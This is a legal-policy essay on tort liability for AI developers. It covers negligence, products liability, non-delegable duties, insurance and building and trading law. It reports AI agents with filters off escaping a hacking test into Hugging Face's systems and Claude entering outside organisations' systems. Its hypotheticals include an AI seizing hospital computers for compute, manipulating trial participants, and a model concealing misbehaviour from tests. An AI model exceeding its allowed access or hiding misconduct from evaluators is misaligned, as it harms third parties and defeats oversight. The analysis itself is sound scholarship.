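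A court could try to close the gap by treating the models' purpose as OpenAI's. Gervais and Nay's approach to attribution would support this. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant also helps a little, because the court attributed the assistant's access to the user, and OpenAI was the user here. But unlike Amazon's customers, who wanted the assistant to enter the site, OpenAI did not want its models to enter Hugging Face.

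A negligence claim would not require intent, and Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. Besides the warnings in May and June, Voss points to a research paper about the same hacking test, co-written by OpenAI employees and published in May. An OpenAI model had captured 210 of the hidden answers, 90 of them through a weakness other than the assigned one. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, they blocked every attempted attack. OpenAI therefore had reason to know that its models strayed from the assigned target and that its filters could stop them.

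The company's best defense for switching off the filters is that nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with them on. That may justify doing so, but such a test needs strong containment and someone watching. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Klonick (2026) sees the incident as an ordinary failure by a company that cut corners, yet she also thinks there is "no clear liability" for it.

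The main problem with the negligence claim is the kind of loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering someone's database without destroying anything, so the owner must spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He thinks tort law currently offers that owner no compensation. Hugging Face might have a stronger claim if it could show that the agents damaged its machines or data. Otherwise, negligence law may not cover its losses. The anti-hacking law does cover them, but it requires an intention that OpenAI probably did not have.

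An employer liability claim would be simpler if the intruder had been human. Voss reports Weil's analogy of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models resemble the rough bouncer, since they were pursuing the goal the company had set. Weil still thinks the claim is unavailable because models are neither people nor employees. He would make frontier developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance from the moment they use a model internally. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm, so even a court that accepted Weil's view might not award Hugging Face compensation.

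### The first lawsuit

Hugging Face had not sued when Voss wrote. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

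The first suit came from an outside nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. LASST accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing the access, without permission (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also cites § 1714.46, California's ban on the autonomy defence. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

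LASST may struggle to show it is entitled to sue. The ban on the autonomy defence applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. California's computer-crime law likewise lets the owner or lessee of the computer sue for damages.

The ban also cannot prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. The sighting in May shows that somebody at OpenAI knew an agent had reached the internet, but not that anyone expected the agents to enter another company's systems. The court may have to decide whether knowing about the internet access is enough.

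### Products liability and models that nobody sold

Products liability law makes a business that sells or distributes a defective product liable to the people the product injures, including bystanders. If a car leaves the factory with a cracked wheel, the manufacturer is liable for the injuries the wheel causes, however careful the manufacturer was. If every car of that model has the same dangerous wheel, the claim is about the design. Many courts then weigh the design's benefits against its risks, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

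This could help the visitor, because the developer did sell Model B. In California, a claimant who proves that a product's design was a substantial factor in the harm can win unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence claim, the visitor would instead have to prove carelessness. It should also make no difference whether Model A or a team of engineers designed the product.

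Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The most important ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a wrongful-death case over a teenager's use of a chatbot. The judge held that the chatbot app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so it does not bind other courts or establish that the app was defective.

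Ramakrishnan finds some support for *Garcia* in decisions about other software. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's app as a product, and a federal judge in California did the same for certain features of social media platforms. But a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products. More rulings may come slowly because most AI injury claims settle before a judge decides them, according to Drexel University's *Q+A* (2025). The European Union has legislated instead, with a Product Liability Directive that covers software.

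Even if Model B is a product, the visitor's complaint about Model T does not fit a design claim well. A jury in a design case considers whether a safer alternative design was feasible, but the visitor complains that nobody tested Model B with an alarm. Ramakrishnan adds that developers do not exactly design a model's weights, since an automated process of trial and error finds them. Pleading both defective design and negligence does not always solve the problem. When a jury cleared the design of the Chevrolet Blazer but found General Motors negligent in designing it, a California court held that the two findings could not both stand.

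The gap is wider when the developer keeps the model for itself. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an unreleased model that a developer uses to sell its other chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no products liability claim because the developer never sold or distributed the model that caused the harm. Hugging Face has no such claim either, because OpenAI was using the models itself.

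The brother can still sue for negligence, but he loses a claim that might have been easier to prove. Losing that claim could decide the outcome of a case if AI systems do most of the development. Suppose Model A takes over a hospital's computers while looking for more processing power to train Model B, and a patient dies when equipment fails. If the developer chose and supervised Model A well, the patient's family may lose their case unless a court recognises a non-delegable duty or applies strict liability.

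Courts could extend products liability to internal use, as they once extended it from sales to leases. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a much larger extension, because a lessor still supplies a product to someone else for commercial reasons. A legislature could more easily create a separate rule for models that developers use internally.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over the model. If it runs Model B only on its own servers and learns about the alarm problem in March, it can correct the model for every customer that month. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

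Whether products liability applies to a free model may depend on why the developer released it. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release might count as commercial distribution if it promotes the developer's other business. A release with no commercial motive almost certainly does not count. If courts dropped the requirement of a commercial motive, a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app could be liable for the same defect as the company that trained it, because products liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution.

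Employer-style liability also fits poorly, because the model no longer acts for the developer after someone else downloads it. Negligence is the main claim left. The victim can argue that the developer should have tested the model more thoroughly before release, or should not have released it at all. This argument is strong if the published version switches off alarms, but much weaker if the developer had trained the model to leave alarms alone and another company trained that behaviour out.

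The victim also has to show which model caused the harm. When customers connect to a developer's servers, the developer can keep logs of what each model did. There may be no such logs if a criminal downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack might therefore be unable to prove that the attacker used a particular developer's model.

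### Lost money and emotional distress

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money or feelings. The poisoned visitor can claim lost wages as well as medical costs, because both follow from a physical injury. But suppose nobody breathes the gas, the fire service closes the street for two days, and a café opposite loses $8,000 in sales. This is a pure economic loss, and the café usually has no claim even if the developer was careless and could have foreseen the closure.

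The best-known American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances. A lender relied on the report and lost money, but New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care. Judges worry that allowing such claims could make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people for one mistake.

Ramakrishnan shows that this rule produces strange results for AI agents. Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger. A human who did this would have committed the tort of deceit. But the model cannot commit a tort, and the developer did not intend to deceive anybody. At worst, the developer carelessly caused a financial loss, so under the usual rule the stranger cannot recover anything from the developer.

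He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem", and it extends beyond financial loss. If a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress, negligence law may offer no remedy, because it compensates for purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone sees a close relative killed. If a security model wrongly locks a shopper inside a store, the shopper may also have no claim against the model's careless developer, since the law generally protects people only against intentional imprisonment.

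Employer-style liability would cover many of these cases, but Ramakrishnan prefers to expand the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He would keep the duty narrow for good reason. A general duty not to cause distress could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot its users had grown attached to. A general duty to prevent fraud by others could expose a programming teacher to liability if a student became a fraudster.

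His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority relied on the allegation that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud.

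A developer could answer that it had no such warning about its model. Ramakrishnan would reply that researchers have seen frontier models deceive people in tests, and that a developer makes its agent while a bank only hires its employee. The precedent would be most useful when the developer had seen the particular model misbehave, as OpenAI had before its models entered Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan would also let courts borrow from the anti-hacking law when they define the new duty. Hugging Face could then claim the cost of its investigation by proving that OpenAI was careless, without proving that anyone intended the intrusion. But the duty would still be to take reasonable care, so a developer that relied sensibly on Model T to test for fraud or hacking could defend itself just as it could in the poisoning case.

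### Victims who cannot prove what went wrong

Before making a claim, a victim has to discover what happened and whose AI did it. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach before its July disclosure had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems. If Anthropic had not searched its records, they might never have found out.

Reporting laws may not help. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), these laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

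In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still did not know, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A claimant would need the same facts to prove negligence. OpenAI published many of them in August, but a company that disclosed less would have been harder to sue.

Lior, who favours employer-style liability, is more optimistic. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would allow much the same inference.

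Even a victim who proves carelessness may be unable to prove that it caused the harm. Weil worries that this will defeat many claims, since it may be impossible to show that one more test would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would be unfair to victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a doctor prescribed too high a dose of a drug. The court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a judge or jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

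The visitor could use this rule if the developer had deleted Model B and experts could no longer run the missing test. Leaving out an alarm test is careless because it makes a silenced alarm more likely, and the visitor was poisoned because an alarm was silenced. But the rule applies only after the visitor has proved carelessness, so it does not help a visitor against a developer that took proper care.

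### Contracts that move the loss to someone else

A developer may be liable and still arrange for someone else to pay. Suppose its contract with the property company caps the developer's liability to the company at one year's fees, $50,000. The contract also requires the company to indemnify the developer for any damages the developer pays because of how the company used Model B.

The visitor wins $2 million and, under joint and several liability, can collect it all from either company. If the property company pays, it can recover at most $50,000 from the developer, whereas if the developer pays, it can demand the full $2 million from the property company. Either way, the property company bears nearly all the loss, even if the flaw was in Model A's training or Model T's tests. Some proposed laws would ban such clauses.

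The indemnity protects the developer only to the extent that the property company can pay. If the property company goes bankrupt after reimbursing $300,000, the developer bears the other $1.7 million. The visitor keeps the full award because the contract affects only how the two companies divide the loss.

Injured customers are in a weaker position than the visitor, because they may have accepted terms that limit their right to sue. Courts do not always enforce those terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to waive any future negligence claim before admitting him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver, partly because patients need hospitals and cannot bargain over the terms. A business that buys access to a model is less likely to get the same protection, especially for financial losses.

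The visitor agreed to nothing, and two companies cannot give away a third person's claim by contract. American manufacturers once usually owed a duty of care only to the buyers they had dealt with. New York's highest court rejected that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), after a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured its owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Cardozo reasoned that Buick's duty arose from the foreseeable danger of a badly made car, not from a contract. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but it was still liable because a reasonable inspection would have found the defect.

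A contract can still be useful evidence. If the developer's terms told customers not to connect Model B to alarms, the developer can argue that the property company ignored a proper warning. The argument is weaker if the developer knew that customers routinely broke the rule. Anthropic and Irregular may have agreed which of them pays when a test goes wrong, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered are still free to sue either company.

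## How liability rules change a developer's choice to automate safety work

Tort law compensates people after an accident, but the prospect of a lawsuit also affects what a company does beforehand. Before each release, a developer decides whether its engineers or its AI system, Model T, will do the safety testing. If the developer must pay for its engineers' mistakes more often than for Model T's, it has a reason to choose Model T even when Model T is worse at the job.

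### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic case for liability is that it makes a company treat harm to others as its own cost. The law should therefore place liability on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, because that party will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The visitor could have done almost nothing about the carbon monoxide. The developer could have run one more test, and the property company could have fitted an alarm that Model B could not switch off, so there is a case for making both pay something.

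Liability does the most good when the victim is a bystander. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic research on accidents and concludes that market pressure already gives companies some incentive to protect customers, who can stop buying a product that injures them. Bystanders who buy nothing from the developer can't apply that pressure.

Negligence law is better at controlling how carefully people do something than how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few if any judges would let a jury call the choice of route negligent. If the driver were strictly liable for every accident, he would take the prettier route only when he valued it more than the added risk.

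Even so, as Ramakrishnan replies to Weil, courts sometimes treat the decision to carry out an activity at all as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find a developer careless for releasing a model with a known and serious danger. It would be much harder for a court to fault a developer just for making too many releases if each one was reasonable.

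### Engineers or AI review: an invented example

Suppose a mistake in the safety review of a new model would cause $300 million of harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every mistake counts as careless, whether an engineer or an AI system makes it. The figures in this example do not come from a real company.

Human review costs $4 million and leaves a 1% chance of the harm, an expected loss of $3 million, for a total expected cost of $7 million. AI review costs $0.5 million but leaves a 3% chance, an expected loss of $9 million, for a total of $9.5 million. Counting everyone's losses, human review is $2.5 million cheaper.

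The developer may ignore losses it doesn't have to pay for. It is vicariously liable for its engineers, so it pays for all their mistakes. When the AI system makes a mistake, the victims have to show that the developer chose or supervised the system badly. Suppose they succeed one time in five. The developer then expects to pay $1.8 million of the $9 million in harm, which brings its total cost for AI review to $2.3 million. Replacing its engineers saves it $4.7 million and leaves the victims with an expected $7.2 million in uncompensated harm.

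A non-delegable duty would make the developer pay for all the AI system's careless mistakes too. The table also shows what happens if the AI system is safer or the developer is poorer.

| Situation | Cost to the developer of human review | Cost to the developer of AI review | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for one in five AI mistakes | $7m | $2.3m | AI, the worse option overall |
| It has a non-delegable duty | $7m | $9.5m | Engineers, the better option |
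| Same duty, but the AI leaves only a 0.5% risk | $7m | $2m | AI, now the better option |
| Same duty and a 3% risk, but it has only $100m to lose | $5m | $3.5m | AI, the worse option overall |

A non-delegable safety duty reduces the financial incentive to automate safety work. Without the duty, replacing engineers with an AI system saves the developer money partly because other people bear the resulting losses. Once the developer has to pay for those losses, it keeps its engineers. Diamantis (2019) recommends treating companies alike whether an employee or an algorithm does a job, because the present rules reward companies for rushing to automate. The recommendation is not meant to stop automation, which Diamantis calls "inevitable and desirable".

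The duty doesn't prevent the developer from switching to the safer AI system either. The developer would switch as soon as the system's risk fell below about 2.2%, more than twice the engineers' 1%, because the savings on review would outweigh the extra harm. That trade is acceptable under the economic argument, though the people at risk might disagree.

Cheaper review may also lead to more releases. Two models with a 1% risk each cause $6 million of expected harm, while ten with a 0.5% risk each cause $15 million. Ordinary negligence law would do little to address this increase if each release was reasonable, but under a nondelegable duty the developer would have to pay for harm from careless mistakes in all ten.

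A real developer could use engineers and AI together. If they missed problems independently, the remaining risk would be only 0.03%, and the total expected cost would be about $4.6 million, less than for either alone. A developer with a non-delegable duty would want both. A developer that paid for only a fifth of AI mistakes would still prefer AI review alone, because its own expected cost would be $2.3 million.

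The example optimistically assumes that victims can always prove carelessness. If they could prove it for only 60% of the AI system's mistakes, AI review would cost the developer $5.9 million under a non-delegable duty, and the developer would still automate. Fear of bad publicity makes the developer less likely to automate, and Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that it deters companies more than damages do.

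### When the damages exceed what the developer has

A developer with $100 million to lose is in the same position as Posner's contractor with few assets, because the other $200 million of harm doesn't affect its decision. Human review costs it $4 million plus 1% of $100 million, or $5 million. AI review costs it $0.5 million plus 3% of $100 million, or $3.5 million, so it automates even though the law makes it liable for all of the harm. With these figures, only a developer with more than $175 million to lose would choose human review.

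Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay damages "judgment-proof", and Trout points to studies of environmental accidents that found strong evidence of the effect. Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but smaller start-ups could not.

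Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, based on mid-2025 figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Those figures are now out of date, since Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But an accident that killed a million people, Weil's example, would probably bankrupt any of these companies.

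Stricter liability can make the problem worse by encouraging developers to automate, as Ramakrishnan points out. Suppose the developer has $150 million to lose. Under a non-delegable duty, human review costs it $5.5 million and AI review $5 million, so it automates. If the law instead held it liable only when it relied on AI alone, human review would cost $4 million and AI review would still cost $5 million, so it would keep its engineers. But victims of the engineers' mistakes would get nothing.

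Ramakrishnan also worries about what a developer does after a disaster, while lawsuits are pending. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may gamble on an even riskier project that could earn enough to save it.

### Making developers buy insurance

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, since a company has no reason to buy coverage for losses it would never pay. Suppose the developer with $100 million must insure against the full $300 million of harm, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $3 million with human review and $9 million with AI review. With the cost of review included, the developer again compares $7 million with $9.5 million, so it keeps its engineers.

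This works only if the insurer can tell how good the review is. If the insurer charged $6 million either way, the developer's total cost would be $6.5 million with automation and $10 million without it, so the developer would automate.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to have this difficulty because they had it with cyberattacks. Cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires that often miss important technical details, and they set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security saves little on premiums. Insurers also lacked data, since most victims did not have to report attacks, and they doubled or tripled many premiums after an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, however,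 credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) a standard precaution.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, agrees that a badly designed requirement could do little good. Trout instead proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only, somewhat as the nuclear industry's insurers do. With so few customers, it could examine each one closely. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance company. Ordinary policies could not replace this cover because they almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

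Insurance cannot replace liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out. Without liability, an insurer does not expect to pay claims, so it has no reason to charge a reckless developer more than a careful one.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Even compulsory insurance covers only as much as insurers can pay. For larger risks, Weil proposes charging developers when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when it can't recruit enough honestly. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages on top because a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse.

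The size of the award would depend on how often near misses happen. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $500 billion of harm, and 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe. Charging $500 million for each near miss would make developers pay, on average, for the catastrophe as well. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each charge would have to be $50 billion, which could bankrupt the developer and bring back the original problem. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if near misses are rare.

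Courts would find the proposal hard to adopt. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change. Someone would also have to estimate the risk of the catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that.

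A developer might also eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. It could have Model T reject every model that misbehaves in small, visible ways, which would let through any model that hides its misbehaviour until the stakes are high. Weil recognises this danger and would base the award on how much precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one.

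### Reasons not to look for problems

A test that finds a danger also creates evidence that the developer knew about it, and that evidence can increase the damages. Ramakrishnan compares AI developers to companies that make toxic substances, which may prefer not to test their products. Regulators can order those companies to test, but have much less power over AI developers. He finds this especially troubling because the public depends on developers to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

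After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found intrusions that might otherwise have gone undetected. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have been better off not searching.

Liability rules can also give a developer a reason to let anyone download a model, because attacks are then harder to trace to the company. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does nothing to offset this incentive, whereas a jury in a negligence case can treat publishing the model as careless.

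Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about disclosure. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good documentation can have this effect.

This argument works best under ordinary negligence law. Under a non-delegable duty, the developer would have less reason to keep records of how carefully it chose and supervised Model T. Records of the tests would still be valuable, especially if a court followed the California brake cases and made the developer prove that nobody had been careless.

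Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could require a developer that injured someone to pay extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. He also suggests that directors who had not hired such experts could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that even this would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

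### Useful products and smaller companies

Liability may also make developers too cautious. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that strict liability could discourage developers from adding safety features. A feature whose goal is "do not crash" malfunctions whenever there is a crash, however well its makers designed it. If every malfunction leads to liability, the developer pays what Geistfeld calls "a perfection tax" for adding the feature. A non-delegable duty to test should avoid most of this problem, because the victim would still have to prove that the testing was careless.

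Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that liability can make people pay twice for the same protection. An injured person's health insurance may already cover the hospital bill, but the developer's liability insurance would cover it again, and customers would pay for that through higher prices. Broad strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it prevented some accidents. Liability limited to careless testing would lead to fewer claims and so duplicate less coverage.

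In reply to worries about innovation, Weil argues that a product whose benefits clearly exceed its risks can bear the cost of liability. Developers and their customers should be willing to continue at much the same pace, with higher prices covering the claims, and should slow down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that developers collect only part of the benefits. This objection is serious for medical chatbots but weaker for a choice between engineers and Model T, because most of the $3.5 million that AI review saves goes to the developer, although customers may gain from lower prices or an earlier release.

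Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, contends that differing state liability rules would put smaller companies at a disadvantage. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to his argument. Smaller companies do have less money for lawyers and premiums, but their limited assets also give them an unfair advantage. AI review would cost the developer with $100 million only $3.5 million, compared with $9.5 million for a richer rival. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a small company with a modest model would need little cover. A small company that wanted to train a very dangerous model might be unable to afford a policy, in which case Weil would not allow the training.

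### Who profits and who gets hurt

The case for liability rests on fairness as well as incentives. Even if the developer would use Model T regardless of the law, it would seem unfair for the company to keep the money it saved on engineers while the visitor, who gained nothing from the arrangement, bore the losses from the poisoning.

Benefit alone is too broad a test, because the tenants also benefit when Model B cuts their heating bills, and nobody thinks they should compensate the visitor. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis would therefore hold a company liable for an algorithm only if the company both benefits substantially from it and has substantial control over it. Diamantis (2020) explains that requiring both protects companies that never expected to benefit, or that had too little control to fix the problem. The developer meets both conditions for Model T, since it saves money by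 using the system and can retrain it or switch it off.

*Just Strict Liability* extends the fairness argument by claiming that people owe one another a kind of care that machines can't give, because a machine can't perceive and understand a situation as a human would. On this view, a company that substitutes a machine for a person has failed the people it affects, even if its decision was reasonable, and should compensate anyone the machine harms.

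Calling this a failure seems odd if the AI system is safer than the people it replaced. With a 0.5% risk, it would halve the expected harm, and a bystander would have good reason to prefer it. But the developer could still afford to compensate victims, because AI review would cost it $2 million including claims, compared with $7 million for human review.

Compensation matters more if the AI system is cheaper but somewhat more dangerous. If the system carries a 2% risk, switching from engineers to AI would double the expected harm from $3 million to $6 million but reduce the total cost from $7 million to $6.5 million. The switch makes economic sense, but the developer has a fair claim to the savings only if it also compensates the people who get hurt.

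## Laws that forbid handing off safety duties in other industries

A legislature can make developers liable for their AI testers' mistakes, even when the developers were careful, without waiting for a court to recognise a non-delegable duty. Lawmakers have done something similar for apartment buildings, stock trading, nuclear power and self-driving cars. They used a different technique each time, and some would be much easier to copy for AI than others.

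### Apartment buildings in New South Wales

Residents had to leave two Sydney high-rises with serious structural damage, Opal Tower in 2018 and Mascot Towers in 2019. People who buy flats with hidden defects mostly suffer pure economic loss, and Australia's High Court had held in 2014 that the builder of a block with such defects owed later owners no duty to prevent that loss.

The state of New South Wales responded with the Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020. Under section 37, anyone who "carries out construction work" must take reasonable care to avoid economic loss caused by defects, and owes this duty to later owners as well as the first. Construction work includes designing the building, supplying products for it, and supervising the work or having "substantive control" over it. Under section 39, a person who owes the duty "is not entitled to delegate that duty", and under section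 40, no one can contract out of it.

Owners enforce the duty by suing. The most important case so far is the High Court of Australia's *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* (2024), in which the owners of an apartment building in North Sydney sued the developer, Madarina, and the head contractor, Pafburn. The two companies replied that others were also at fault, including the waterproofing subcontractor, the architect, the supplier of the cladding panels, the private certifier and the local council.

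They made this argument because New South Wales has a proportionate liability scheme for many claims about property damage and financial loss. Each wrongdoer pays only its own share, even if another wrongdoer is insolvent. Suppose repairs cost $10 million, and a court finds the waterproofing firm 60% responsible and the head contractor 40%. The head contractor pays $4 million. If the waterproofing firm is insolvent, the owners lose the other $6 million.

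The High Court ruled by four votes to three that Madarina and Pafburn could not use the scheme to reduce their liability. The majority read section 39 as creating a non-delegable duty, which a company cannot satisfy just by hiring a competent subcontractor. Under another statute, the Civil Liability Act 2002, someone who breaches a non-delegable duty is vicariously liable for whoever did the work. The majority concluded that the two companies would be "100% liable" for their subcontractors' carelessness. In the example, the head contractor would owe the full $10 million. It could then sue the waterproofing firm for its share, but would bear that loss itself if the firm was bankrupt.

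The case was about which defences the companies could raise, so the court did not decide whether they were liable. The owners still had to prove that someone had been careless and that this had caused their loss.

Justices Gordon, Edelman and Steward dissented. In their view, a company that hires a plumber does not itself "carry out" the plumbing. A head contractor that supervises the plumber must do so with reasonable care, and section 39 stops it from delegating that duty, but the section does not make it liable for the plumbing itself. They thought it would be "an odd result" if a builder were liable for the carelessness of a specialist it had chosen carefully, in a field where the builder had no expertise. The same words also appear in parts of the Act that create criminal offences. They expected Parliament to have said so if it had meant to increase builders' risks and insurance premiums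 so dramatically.

The majority answered that the criminal provisions apply only to the people they name. It also relied on the speech introducing the bill, in which the minister promised owners better redress and spoke of builders' "individual and collective responsibility". If owners had to pursue every firm on a building site for its own share, they would face the complexity the Act was meant to remove.

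An AI developer would use the dissenters' argument to say that its own job was to choose and supervise Model T, the AI system that tested its new model, and that it did this well. Since a single vote decided *Pafburn*, a legislature that simply copied section 39 could not be sure that courts would reject this argument. A safer law would require the developer to ensure that the testing itself meets a standard of reasonable care.

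The legislature would also have to mention software, because the section of the Civil Liability Act that the majority relied on covers work entrusted to "a person", and Model T is not a person. As in California, a developer should not be able to assign a share of the blame to software. But the developer could still argue that nobody had failed to take reasonable care, and the non-delegation clause might then have nothing to apply to.

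The neighbouring state of Victoria has no such duty. *Statutory duties of care for construction work* (Bell, 2025) compares *Pafburn* with litigation there over combustible cladding on Melbourne's Lacrosse building. The builder was in effect liable to the apartment owners for all of the repairs, but it transferred 97% of that liability to the consultants responsible for the cladding. It could do so because it had taken reasonable care in leaving the decision to them. Bell also describes a New South Wales case in which a court held a building company's only director personally liable for how he supervised the work.

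Even New South Wales allows some reliance on others. Under section 22, a builder commits an offence by not taking all reasonable steps to comply with the building code, but has a defence if it reasonably followed a design that a registered designer had declared compliant. The builder might still have to compensate the owners, because careful reliance is not a defence to that claim under the Act. This division is sensible, since a conviction punishes the builder, while compensation only determines who pays for the repairs.

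In August 2026 the state's parliament passed a new Act that will replace the 2020 one. *NSW Parliament passed Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Bill 2026* (Hales, Sundercombe and Boswell, 2026) explains that the duty will remain non-delegable. The minister said the new Act seeks to uphold the existing interpretation of the duty, which includes *Pafburn*. Most of the new Act has no start date yet, according to MBA NSW's *NSW building law reforms*, so the 2020 Act still applies.

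### Automated stock trading

Financial regulators have focused more on who controls a safety check than on who pays when it fails. Some American brokers with direct access to a stock exchange used to let customers' computers trade through their connection without checking the orders first. A faulty program could therefore send thousands of mistaken orders before anyone noticed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that a broker must have controls that block apparently mistaken orders and trades the customer is not allowed to make. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

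According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may use software written by another company if the broker keeps exclusive control of the software and investigates it properly, rather than just accepting the seller's assurances. A broker may also give a customer control over certain regulatory checks, but only if the customer is itself a broker, is better placed to run those checks and is not trading for its own account.

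Some brokers have delegated too much to other companies. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, and that others let a trading venue set their financial limits.

The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a large broker that traded using its own software. On 1 August 2012 Knight introduced new code, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Old code on that server began sending unwanted orders. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but no one acted on them. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than four million orders to the market. It lost over $460 million, and in 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

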